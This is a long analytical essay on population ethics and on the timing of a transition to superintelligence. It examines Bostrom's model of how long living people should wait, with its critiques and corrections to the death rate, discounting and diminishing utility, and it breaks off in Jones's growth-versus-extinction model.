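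*Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations*, a 2019 essay, reports that the philosopher Michael Plant used a view like this to argue for concentrating on short-run effects on long-lived creatures that already exist. The essay replies that even on these views, the possibility of very large future populations of people who will exist whatever we do may dominate. The inhabitants of a distant planet would be such people, if our descendants could one day help or harm them.

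Others count everyone who will actually exist. Who counts then depends on the decision the standard is supposed to guide. The people born after a slow transition count if society waits, because they will then exist, but not if it goes ahead now. Thornley notes that some versions require a couple to have a child if they do have one and forbid it if they don't, which gives the couple little guidance in deciding.

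A more promising approach compares people across outcomes without requiring them to be the same person. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham pairs anyone who exists in both outcomes with themselves, and then gives as many of the remaining people as possible a counterpart in the other outcome. Bobby becomes Amy's counterpart, so creating Amy is like giving one person a life of 1 when she could have had 100. Philosophers call such views wide, and call views that permit the couple to create Amy narrow.

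Thornley argues that narrow views have a worse problem than the original case of Amy and Bobby. It arises when the couple can also create both of them with mediocre lives of 10 each. If the couple may still create Amy alone at 1, they may choose what is worse for her, even though creating both would also give Bobby a good life and leave the two equal. If they may create both, they may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add one more mediocre life, which even the total view forbids. If they must create Bobby alone, adding an option they may not choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this last result to a diner who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

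For a choice about timing, the difference between narrow and wide views is very large. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sketches a wide theory that can handle risk. It compares:

- the welfare of people who exist under both options;
- the welfare of the other people, up to the smaller of the two expected numbers;
- the welfare of the excess people in the larger group, but only if their lives would be bad.

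In the example, going now leads to an expected 800 later people, and waiting leads to 1,000. The 200 excess people would have good lives on average, so they don't count under Thomas's rule. The remaining 800 under each option have the same average welfare, 50, so the comparison depends on the ten living people, who do better by going now.

But suppose the extra preparation also makes later lives slightly better, raising their average from 50 to 51. The 800 later people gain 800 in total and the living lose only 400, so waiting becomes the better choice. It breaks even if later lives improve by just 1%. On this view, a lower risk of extinction matters only for the sake of the living, but a slightly better society afterwards can outweigh everything the living would gain from speed. Someone who accepts this view should care less about how long a delay lasts and more about whether people use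 the time to build better institutions.

Wide views run into difficulty when a choice comes in stages. Suppose a couple first decide whether to have Amy, and years later whether to have Bobby. Each decision on its own seems optional, so they could have Amy and then decline to have Bobby. But a wide view forbids that outcome when they make the choice all at once. According to Thornley, wide views therefore make it matter whether someone pulls one lever or two. This is awkward when judging the pace of a transition, which companies and governments would set through hundreds of separate decisions over many years.

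### Happy and miserable lives

Most people who are neutral about creating happy people are not neutral about creating miserable ones. The asymmetry is the view that we ought not to create people whose lives would certainly be bad, but need not create people whose lives would certainly be good. Thomas explains its appeal by noting that someone with a miserable life can complain that we created her, whereas if we never create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

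The simplest way to apply the idea is to count bad lives and ignore good ones. In the small example, the 100 miserable people subtract 4,000 from the value of either ordinary success. Going now is then worth 80% of −3,000, or −2,400, and waiting is worth −3,600. Alarmingly, going now scores higher partly because it has a 20% chance of killing everyone before any miserable people are born. The catastrophe scores zero, which is higher than either ordinary success.

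Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *require* us to do something and reasons that merely *justify* it. The prospect of 900 good lives may justify creating a future that also contains 100 bad ones, even if it can't require anyone to create it.

People who accept this must still decide whether good lives can also justify a loss to those already alive. On what Thomas calls hard views, they can't, so the ten people would have to go now unless waiting improved later lives. On soft views, the good lives protected by waiting could justify the loss without requiring it, so the ten people could either go now or wait. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a person-affecting theory that Thornley classifies as soft. In this theory, reasons depend entirely on what people could say for or against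 an act from their own points of view.

Chappell argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that the asymmetry is not a basic moral principle. Parents usually have to sacrifice a great deal to have a child, but very little to avoid having a miserable one. Our reasons to create happy people may therefore be real but seldom amount to a duty. This would weaken the asymmetry as a reason to ignore the long future, though a society could still object that waiting requires too great a sacrifice.

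The long future still matters under the asymmetry. If waiting halved the number of miserable people in the example, its value on the simplest version would be −1,600, better than the −2,400 for going now. Thomas concludes that a great many views support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, and that many of them require sacrifices from the present generation to improve later lives in particular ways. On these views, for instance, a delay that prevented a cruel regime from becoming permanent could be worth more than one that prevented extinction.

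### Critical levels and averages

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed views on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a critical level. If the level is 5, a person with a welfare of 60 adds 55, and a person with a welfare of 1 subtracts 4. The crowded outcome scores −399,600, so this approach avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Going now is worth 36,800 and waiting is worth 45,400, so it favors waiting, as the total view does.

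A drawback of this view is that adding people who are glad to be alive can make things worse. Creating 100 people at welfare level 1 subtracts 400, while creating one person in agony at −100 subtracts only 105, so the second counts as better. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

Whether waiting is better also depends on the critical level. In the example, later lives average 50, and waiting is better only if the level is below 48. If the level were 60, the society would do better to have no later people at all.

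The average view judges a population by its average welfare. It also rejects the crowded outcome, where the average is only about 1. But it gives two different answers about speed, depending on how it treats risk:

| Method | Go now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average each outcome, then weight by probability | 40.4 | 49.9 |
| Divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people | 50.4 | 49.9 |

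Thomas shows that three principles for extending a theory to risky choices lead someone who maximises average welfare to the second method. Under that method, the catastrophe barely lowers the average, because very few people exist in that outcome. The verdict on a 20% risk of extinction therefore depends on a technical choice about how to calculate the average.

The table also leaves out the dead. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines how average views treat existential catastrophe when there is a large background population that nobody can affect, such as past people and perhaps wild animals or distant aliens. Suppose N people have already lived with an average welfare of z, and the future would add F people with an average of w. The average then changes by

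F × (w − z) / (N + F)

If N is very large compared with F, the change is almost proportional to F × (w − z). The average view then acts like a critical-level view with z as the critical level. It gives a strong reason to prevent catastrophe if later lives would be better than past ones, and a reason to welcome catastrophe if they would be worse. But it means that the case for waiting could depend on how happy medieval peasants were, or on whether sparrows are included in the average, which is hard to believe.

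### Bostrom's argument about speed and safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered what a person-affecting form of utilitarianism implies. He defined it broadly, as concern for people who exist now and people who will come to exist. But because almost any important choice changes who will exist, he concluded that in practice only people alive now have anything to gain or lose.

Bostrom then considered whether living people would survive long enough to benefit from the new technology. If not, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He thought that would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to the harm that poverty and disease already do. Preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

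Living people have much more at stake if they might survive to enjoy enormously long lives. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how badly people predict technology. He conceded that extra money does little for someone already rich, but he saw no clear reason why extra healthy life or greater mental powers should lose their value in the same way. A catastrophe would deprive living people of these benefits, but so would dying of old age the year before they arrive. Only a person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to trade safety against speed, because for a total utilitarian it is enough that somebody enjoys the future, even if nobody now alive does.

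The argument for speed therefore depends entirely on the living receiving the benefits. Suppose success adds nothing to anyone's life, and the choice is between a 10% risk of extinction today and a 5% risk in ten years. By going ahead today, the average person loses an expected four years, which is 10% of their remaining 40. By waiting, they lose an expected year and a half, which is 5% of the roughly 30 years they will have left after a decade. The expected loss keeps shrinking with longer delays and reaches zero once everyone now alive has died, so that would be the best time for them. Without longer lives to gain, a view that counts only existing people would be extremely cautious, even though it places no value on humanity's survival after the present generation.

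Now suppose success adds B years to the life of everyone who reaches it. About 7.75% of people die during the ten-year wait and miss out. The average number of years each person can expect is

- going today: 0.9 × (40 + B)
- waiting ten years: 38.5 + 0.876 × B

These are equal when B is about 105. Going today is better only if success would add more than a century to the average survivor's life.

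Bostrom's more recent figure of 1,400 years is far above that threshold. It would be enough even if success had only an 8% chance of bringing such long lives and otherwise added nothing. At a 1% chance, success would have to lengthen lives by more than 10,000 years. The billions of subjective years mentioned in Bostrom's 2003 paper would suffice, but the case for speed would then depend on a small chance of something no one has ever experienced.

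### How much extinction matters on person-affecting views

Preventing extinction is important even if future lives don't count, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, who would lose about 320 billion years of life between them. Lowering the risk by one percentage point saves as many years in expectation as preventing the deaths of 80 million people with 40 years left. EJT (2024), however, writes in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* that if adding happy people is neutral, effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with limited resources) are probably spending far too much on existential risk.

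Whether this makes safety work a good use of money depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this year and $1 billion would cut that chance by a hundredth. The money would save an expected 320,000 years of life, at about $3,100 per year. Rich countries often pay more than that for a year of healthy life, but a malaria charity does far better. In Thornley's example, $4,500 saves a child who lives another 70 years, which comes to $64 per year. If the chance of extinction were 1% instead, the same proportional reduction would cost only $31 per year of life, less than the malaria charity. A person who cares only about the living but thinks a dangerous transition is near could therefore make preventing extinction her first priority.

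She might still oppose a long delay. Safety research costs money, but waiting means that more people die before the transition, and she counts their lives at full value. On the total view, both losses are small compared with the value of a safer long future. On the person-affecting view, added safety can justify the spending without justifying the deaths, so someone could want to spend a hundred times more on safety and also want the transition to come soon.

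The living also care about other people. Bostrom points out that a grandmother may want a later and safer transition for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. He also accepts that people may have preferences about future generations that have nothing to do with their own interests. If it is bad for a person when her deepest hopes fail, even after her death, then a count of life years leaves out some of the harm that extinction does to the living. There is no such additional harm if only experiences matter.

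Bostrom's 2026 paper has drawn objections from people who, by its reasoning, would benefit from acceleration. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is partly worried for himself, since he doubts that he will reach 65 before AI kills him. This is a disagreement about the size of the risk, which he and Bostrom could have even if they agreed that only existing people count.

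Even when everyone agrees on the risk, two very different policies can come out equally good if we count only the expected years of people now alive. Suppose one policy has a 3% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of killing everyone. A second policy is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give the average person 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so by this count they are equally good and both better than leaving things alone. But the first will probably end humanity, while the second deliberately sacrifices most people for the benefit of a few. Someone who thinks either difference matters has to consider more than expected years.

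## What a delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom measures the cost of a delay to living people in expected years of life, though this measure leaves a good deal out. He starts with a choice between making the transition today and never making it, and then lets people choose the date.

### Now or never

Bostrom gets his average of 40 remaining years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. His figure of 1,400 years after a successful transition assumes that medicine would permanently keep people's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents.

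If the transition kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of death before and after the transition, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after, the highest tolerable risk is

1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

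| Life expectancy after success | Later years equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, the transition adds only 20 years of life. Even then, a person who wants to maximize their expected years of life should accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

This model is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a 10% risk of extinction must shorten our lives on average. It does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and Bostrom said so when a reader took it that way. It shows only that life expectancy rises, and does not account for how the years are distributed or whether the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom also said he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point.

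The result also doesn't show that going now is better than waiting. Suppose the risk is 96% today, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Going ahead at once gives the average person 56 expected years, compared with 40 if the transition never happens. But waiting ten years gives about 730, even with Bostrom's high estimate of how many people would die in the meantime.

The calculation also treats every failure as immediate death for everyone. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, which would make an even higher risk tolerable. A reader of the paper worried that failure could instead be worse than death, if the people who control the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to lives as long as those after a success, but as bad as those would be good, the highest tolerable risk would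 fall from 97% to about 65%.

### Choosing a date

In Bostrom's surgical analogy, the best date for the operation depends on the patient's risk of dying while she waits, how quickly surgeons improve, how long and how well she would live afterwards, and how much she cares about years in the distant future.

Bostrom's patient would live only a few more months without surgery, which fits a frail 90-year-old much better than a healthy 20-year-old.

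To find the best date for the average person, Bostrom assumes that m0 is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

A person's expected years, if the transition happens after t years, are

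E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

The first part is the time she can expect to live during the wait. The second is her chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the transition succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the date that makes E(t) as large as possible, consider waiting slightly longer when the current risk is p. For each year of waiting, the chance of success rises by r × p, which is worth r × p / m1 years of life, and the person also gets to live the extra year. But she has a chance m0 of dying and missing a transition that would have given her (1 − p) / m1 expected years. At the best date these balance:

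1 + r × p / m1 = m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already below this level, the society should go ahead immediately. Otherwise it should wait for

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a society should stop waiting once the risk falls to 18.6%. It should therefore wait about 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%, and not at all if it starts at 10%.

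A society using this rule does eventually act here, because the risk is lower each time it repeats the calculation. One reader worried that it would decide every year to wait another three, but after one year of a three-year wait, the formula gives two more years.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

One might expect that the faster safety research goes, the longer it is worth waiting for. But the best wait is short when progress is very slow and short again when it is very fast. For a society that starts with a 50% risk, Bostrom finds:

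| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | none |
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | about 1 year |

If the risk starts at 50% and a year of safety work removes 1% of it, the risk falls by half a percentage point. During that year, 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived a transition made at the start. Waiting therefore lowers the average chance of survival by 1.25 points through these deaths and raises it by only half a point through added safety. If a year of work instead removes 99% of the risk, waiting is extremely worthwhile at first, but after a year only about half a point of risk is left, so there is little reason to wait longer.

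If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes 7% or 8% of the risk each year. If safety work removes less than about 2.3% a year, the society should go ahead at once.

Slow progress does justify a long wait if the initial risk is extremely high. At 95%, people who die during the wait lose little, since the transition would almost certainly have killed them anyway. If safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, the best wait is then about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3, a misprint that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

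### How impatience affects the wait

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. With a pure time preference of ρ, the stopping risk becomes (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r), and the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r) / (m0 − m1)]

At a discount rate of ρ = 3%, the wait lengthens from 8 months to about 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it starts at 50%.

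Discounting favours waiting here because most of the transition's benefits are far away. At 3% a year, Bostrom's 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is therefore less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, down from 35 times before discounting. A catastrophe would still take away the next few decades, which keep most of their value, so an impatient person has more reason to protect them. In the now-or-never choice, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

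But this changes if life after the transition is much better as well as longer. Waiting then postpones the better life, which an impatient person dislikes. The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. Most of the figures are Bostrom's, and the others follow from his formula.

| ρ, per year | Later life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
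|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

Better quality of life hardly matters without discounting, because the extra years already make success far more valuable than ordinary life. Discounting removes much of the value of those extra years, so the quality of the first few decades matters more.

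In this example, discounting favours haste rather than delay once a year of life after the transition is more than about 23% better than a year now. Bostrom expects a far larger improvement, with restored health and much greater wealth. A patient person therefore has more reason to hurry than an impatient one only if the transition would make life much longer but not much better.

Better lives after the transition strengthen the case for speed only up to a limit, because they raise both the gain from arriving sooner and the loss from never arriving. Even if later life were infinitely good, the society should still wait while the risk is above (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r), which is 34% at ρ = 3% and 10% safety progress.

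### The death rate

Bostrom's short waits depend heavily on an annual death rate (m0) of 2.5%, which is too high. Each day 170,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die, or 0.76% a year, so his rate is about three times the actual one. At his rate, 1.8 billion of the people now alive would die in the next ten years, not 620 million.

He chose 2.5% because it gives people an average of 40 years to live, which is roughly right. But no constant death rate can match both that average and the number of people dying now. If the current rate of 0.76% a year never changed, the average person would have 132 years left. The rate is low because much of the world is young, and it will rise among people now alive as they grow old.

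This problem doesn't affect the now-or-never result, which uses only the 40-year average. But it undermines the timing rule, because the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and few of the deaths that make up the average will happen in the next few years.

With m0 at 0.76%, the stopping risk falls from 18.6% to 6.1%. The best wait from a 20% risk is then about 11 years instead of 8 months. This is somewhat too long, because it ignores ageing. If the death rate starts at 0.76% and grows by 3.7% a year, people have about 40 years left on average, so both facts fit. The best wait is then a little over eight years. These corrections are not Bostrom's, but they use his method and change only the death rate:

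| Risk today | Bostrom's 2.5% | Constant 0.76% | 0.76%, rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 4.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24.5 years | 18.2 years |

With the rising death rate and a 20% risk of extinction if the transition happens today, the average person can expect about 1,134 years of life if it happens after 8 months and about 1,200 if it happens after 8.4 years. The earlier date gives living people about 5% fewer expected years and more than doubles the risk of extinction, from 8% to 19%. Waiting 20 years still gives them about 1,110 expected years, almost as many as the 1,120 from a transition today.

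The reader who found the misprint reproduced Bostrom's table and tested how much it depends on Bostrom's moral assumptions, but kept the 2.5% death rate. That rate seems a more basic problem, because it matters even to people who accept the rest of the model.

The first of two arguments for shorter waits is that the daily death toll leaves out the background risk of disasters such as nuclear war, which Bostrom raises in the discussion under his paper. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone, and a successful transition would remove that risk. With the constant death rate, the 11-year wait falls to about 6.5 years, or to 3.6 if the chance is 1% a year. For the total annual risk of death to reach Bostrom's 2.5%, the chance of such a disaster would have to be about 1.7% a year, or 16% per decade, which is very high.

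The second defence is that life after the transition would be better, and people are impatient for it. If later life is twice as good, ρ is 3% and the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is a little over two years at the real death rate and zero at Bostrom's rate. If later life is ten times as good, the best wait is zero at both rates. The death rate matters less here because impatience supplies most of the reason to hurry. This defence therefore rests mainly on ρ rather than on the 170,000 people who die each day, and many people who think about future welfare would set ρ at zero.

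### If long life comes late, reaches few people or comes anyway

Bostrom assumes that everyone who survives a successful transition immediately gets the low death rate. If treatments instead take ten years to reach people, who keep dying at the old rate in the meantime, success is worth about 1,100 years of life per person rather than 1,400. With Bostrom's other numbers and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is still only about 9 months. Postponing the transition by a year also postpones the treatments by a year, so about as many additional people miss them as would if the treatments arrived immediately.

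A lag between the transition and the treatments matters much more if people can shorten it while they wait for the transition. Suppose the treatments would arrive in ten years whether the transition happened today or in ten years, because clinical trials are the bottleneck and can start now. Nobody would then lose the longer life by waiting ten years, and waiting would be better for living people as long as it made the transition safer. Such an early start is less likely if only superintelligence could discover the treatments, since there would be nothing to test before it arrived.

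The treatments might also reach only some people. One reader of the paper listed reasons to expect this, including high prices, national restrictions and an elite keeping the treatments for itself, and asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the highest tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice would be about 1 in 80,000.

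| Share of people who get 1,400 years | Average life expectancy after success | Highest tolerable risk, now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% | 13.4 years |

The last column uses Bostrom's death rate, so the real waits would probably be longer. The averages also obscure a conflict between people who would get the treatment and people who would not. If one person in ten gets it, the other nine gain no extra years and still bear the full risk of catastrophe. It is hard to see why they should accept a 77% chance of death because someone else would gain enormously. Bostrom discusses differences between old and young and between rich and poor, including the argument that giving priority to the worse off favours speed, but he sets aside who would receive the benefits of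 success.

Finally, long life might come without the transition. If medicine had a 30% chance of giving living people 1,400 years, they could expect an average of 448 years without the transition instead of 40. The highest tolerable risk would then fall from 97% to 68%. If the chance were 50%, it would fall to 49%.

Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait, even if the treatment were not yet available. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might choose to wait 50 years for a very safe transition. The first 5 years would carry the present risk of death and the next 45 about a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as 9.5 years are now.

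He also tests this in a more detailed model, in which safety research progresses quickly at first and then slows. In one case, with a 50% initial risk and ρ at 3%, the best wait rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls to the post-transition level before the transition. With ρ at 1.5%, the best wait is 14.9 years. Even if nobody died, people might not wait forever, because they would still want the better life after the transition.

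A reader objected that Bostrom treats medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the main results assume that it won't happen. Bostrom replied to similar comments that progress on ageing has been slow, and that effective treatments might be too expensive to help much worldwide. He hoped that AI could speed up the research before superintelligence arrives, and saw this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

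Readers also brought up cryonics, which means preserving a person's body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, some people who die during a delay could still benefit from the transition, so the delay would do less harm. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. The argument would be much stronger if cryonics were common.

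### The dispute over the paper's scope

The most common objection to the paper is that counting only people now alive decides the result in advance. Haggstrom calls the passage in which Bostrom restricts himself to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer objections to the reckless conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the postponed half of the analysis may come too late to matter. He also fears that policymakers will take the paper as advice.

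Haggstrom also thinks the paper misdescribes the people it does count. It measures their well-being but gives little weight to what they want, and many of them want humanity to continue. Haggstrom himself cares about future generations, so a model of his interests that leaves out that concern is incomplete. Jan Kulveit made a similar point on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper. People want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

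Another commenter compared the paper to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality. He also complained that some of the paper's main claims come without conditions, including the claim that surgery is the right analogy. A failed operation kills only the patient, but a failed transition would also keep all later generations from existing.

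Bostrom answered that he thinks the existing-people view may be one part of a more complicated correct view, but that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it is useful to study one part at a time, as his earlier papers did with the view that counts all future people. He pointed out that the new paper's title mentions existing people, and that the text says the paper does not support any particular policy by itself. He replied to Kulveit that an analysis of surgical risks can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from her.

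He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on present comforts, and they leave large debts to later generations. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. Another commenter defended Bostrom by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not consider it uniquely bad.

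Bostrom is right that a philosopher may work out what a view implies without holding it, but his critics are right that his conclusion is very sensitive to the choice to count only people now alive. The reader who reran the model supposed instead that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best date for the living alone is 8 months away and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall from 18.6% at 8 months to about 6%.

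In every case in Bostrom's table, including those in which he recommends going ahead at once, the same sacrifice allowed a delay of at least four years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the delay could be at least 28 years. A small concern for the future has such a large effect because expected years change slowly around the best date. In the 20% case, waiting five years instead of eight months reduces living people's expected years by only 2.4%, even at Bostrom's death rate, and lowers the risk of extinction to about 12%.

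## How much added centuries are worth to the person who lives them

Apart from discounting, the calculations so far have counted every year of life equally, so a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as a life of 40. Many people would disagree, since ten more years seem worth more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390. If that is right, the earlier figures overstate how much living people would gain from a successful transition, and they should take less risk to get it.

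### A coin flip for twice the years

Bostrom illustrates the point with a coin flip. Heads doubles your remaining life, and tails kills you immediately. Your expected years stay the same, so you should be indifferent if each year is equally valuable to you. If heads also adds one more year, you should accept. Bostrom thinks few people would take the bet, even with the extra year.

A person might also refuse the coin flip because most of the added years would be frail ones with today's medicine, or because she is impatient. At a pure time preference of 3% a year, 80 years are worth only 1.3 times as much as 40, so an impatient person would want a 77% chance of heads even if she thought a late year was as good as an early one. Refusing is therefore weak evidence of how much someone would value centuries of good health. Using both a discount rate and a diminishing value of years also risks counting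 the same reluctance twice.

To model diminishing value, Bostrom uses a standard formula:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the amount of life a person has left, adjusted for quality and discounting, and u is how much it is worth to her. Economists say this utility function has constant relative risk aversion, because a person with it feels the same about staking half her remaining life whether she has ten years left or a thousand. If γ (gamma) is 0, every year counts the same. Otherwise, making a life 1% longer makes one more year worth γ% less. η plays the same role for dollars in the Ramsey formula.

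Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives. The table applies the formula, without discounting, to his now-or-never choice and also includes higher values.

| γ | Chance of heads needed to accept the coin flip | Value of 1,400 years, compared with 40 | Highest tolerable risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35 times | 97% |
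| 0.15 | 55% | 21 times | 95% |
| 0.26 | 60% | 14 times | 93% |
| 0.35 | 64% | 10 times | 90% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5.9 times | 83% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 2.4 times | 59% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 1.4 times | 30% |

At a γ of 0.26, the long life loses more than half its relative value, but the tolerable risk barely changes because a gain worth 14 lifetimes is still large. To reject a 20% risk of extinction on these grounds alone, a person would need a γ above about 0.94, and she would then refuse to risk death to double her remaining life unless she had a 96% chance of success. With a discount rate of 3% and life twice as good after the transition, a 20% risk becomes unacceptable when γ exceeds about 0.83. Once γ reaches 1, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no reward could justify any risk of it, yet people accept small risks of death when they cross roads.

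Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would make such a trade at all. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He calls it paternalism to override them on the ground that they misunderstand their own interests. His prediction is a guess, but a plausible one. Diminishing value is a poor explanation for such a refusal, since patients regularly accept a 1% or 2% risk of death in heart surgery for a few more years. More likely, people don't believe they would live to 1,000, don't want to, or object to risking everyone else's life as well as their own.

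### What diminishing value does to the date

The effect on timing is moderate. The table shows the best length of time to wait before the transition when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the discount rate is 3%, and life after the transition is twice as good. The first four rows are Bostrom's, and the last two follow from his formula.

| γ | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
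|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.7 years |
| 0.15 | 2 months | 7.7 years |
| 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 0.35 | 1.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 10.0 years |
| 0.75 | 5.3 years | 11.5 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, a society with γ at 0.26 goes ahead once the risk has fallen to 20.6%, while a society with γ at 0 goes ahead at 24.7%.

Some of the results look odd. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes only a thousandth of it each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is 3.1 days, even though three days of such work achieve almost nothing. This happens because the formula counts life from today, as if nobody had lived before, and so gives enormous value to a person's next few days.

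A more serious problem is that Bostrom's x is an average that already allows for the ordinary chance of dying during the wait. He therefore treats the transition as a gamble, which a cautious person dislikes, but treats the deaths during a delay as a small, certain shortening of everyone's life. Waiting is also a gamble for an individual, because if she died in the third year of a delay, she would lose the same centuries whether a stroke or the transition killed her.

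This choice accounts for most of the added delay. Starting from a 20% risk, with no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, the best wait is 8 months if every year counts the same. With γ at 0.26, Bostrom's method lengthens it to about 3.1 years, while applying the same curve to how long each person actually lives gives only about 11 months. Someone who wants the longer wait needs a reason other than diminishing value to fear a catastrophe more than the same number of separate deaths, and there may well be one.

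Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, which caps the value of a life. With his setting and no discounting, the cap is 250 years at full value, and a life of 1,400 years would be worth 249. The highest tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice would be about 85%. A cap matters far more when the benefit is money, as in the next model.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a society that can use AI to grow much richer but may go extinct as a result. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

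In his simpler model, the society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by a fixed percentage and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is roughly six. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by this value. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable in dollars, so they should stop when

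value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year. The ratio is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on η. (Jones writes it as γ, but it applies to consumption, whereas Bostrom's γ applies to years of life.)

| η | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
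|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
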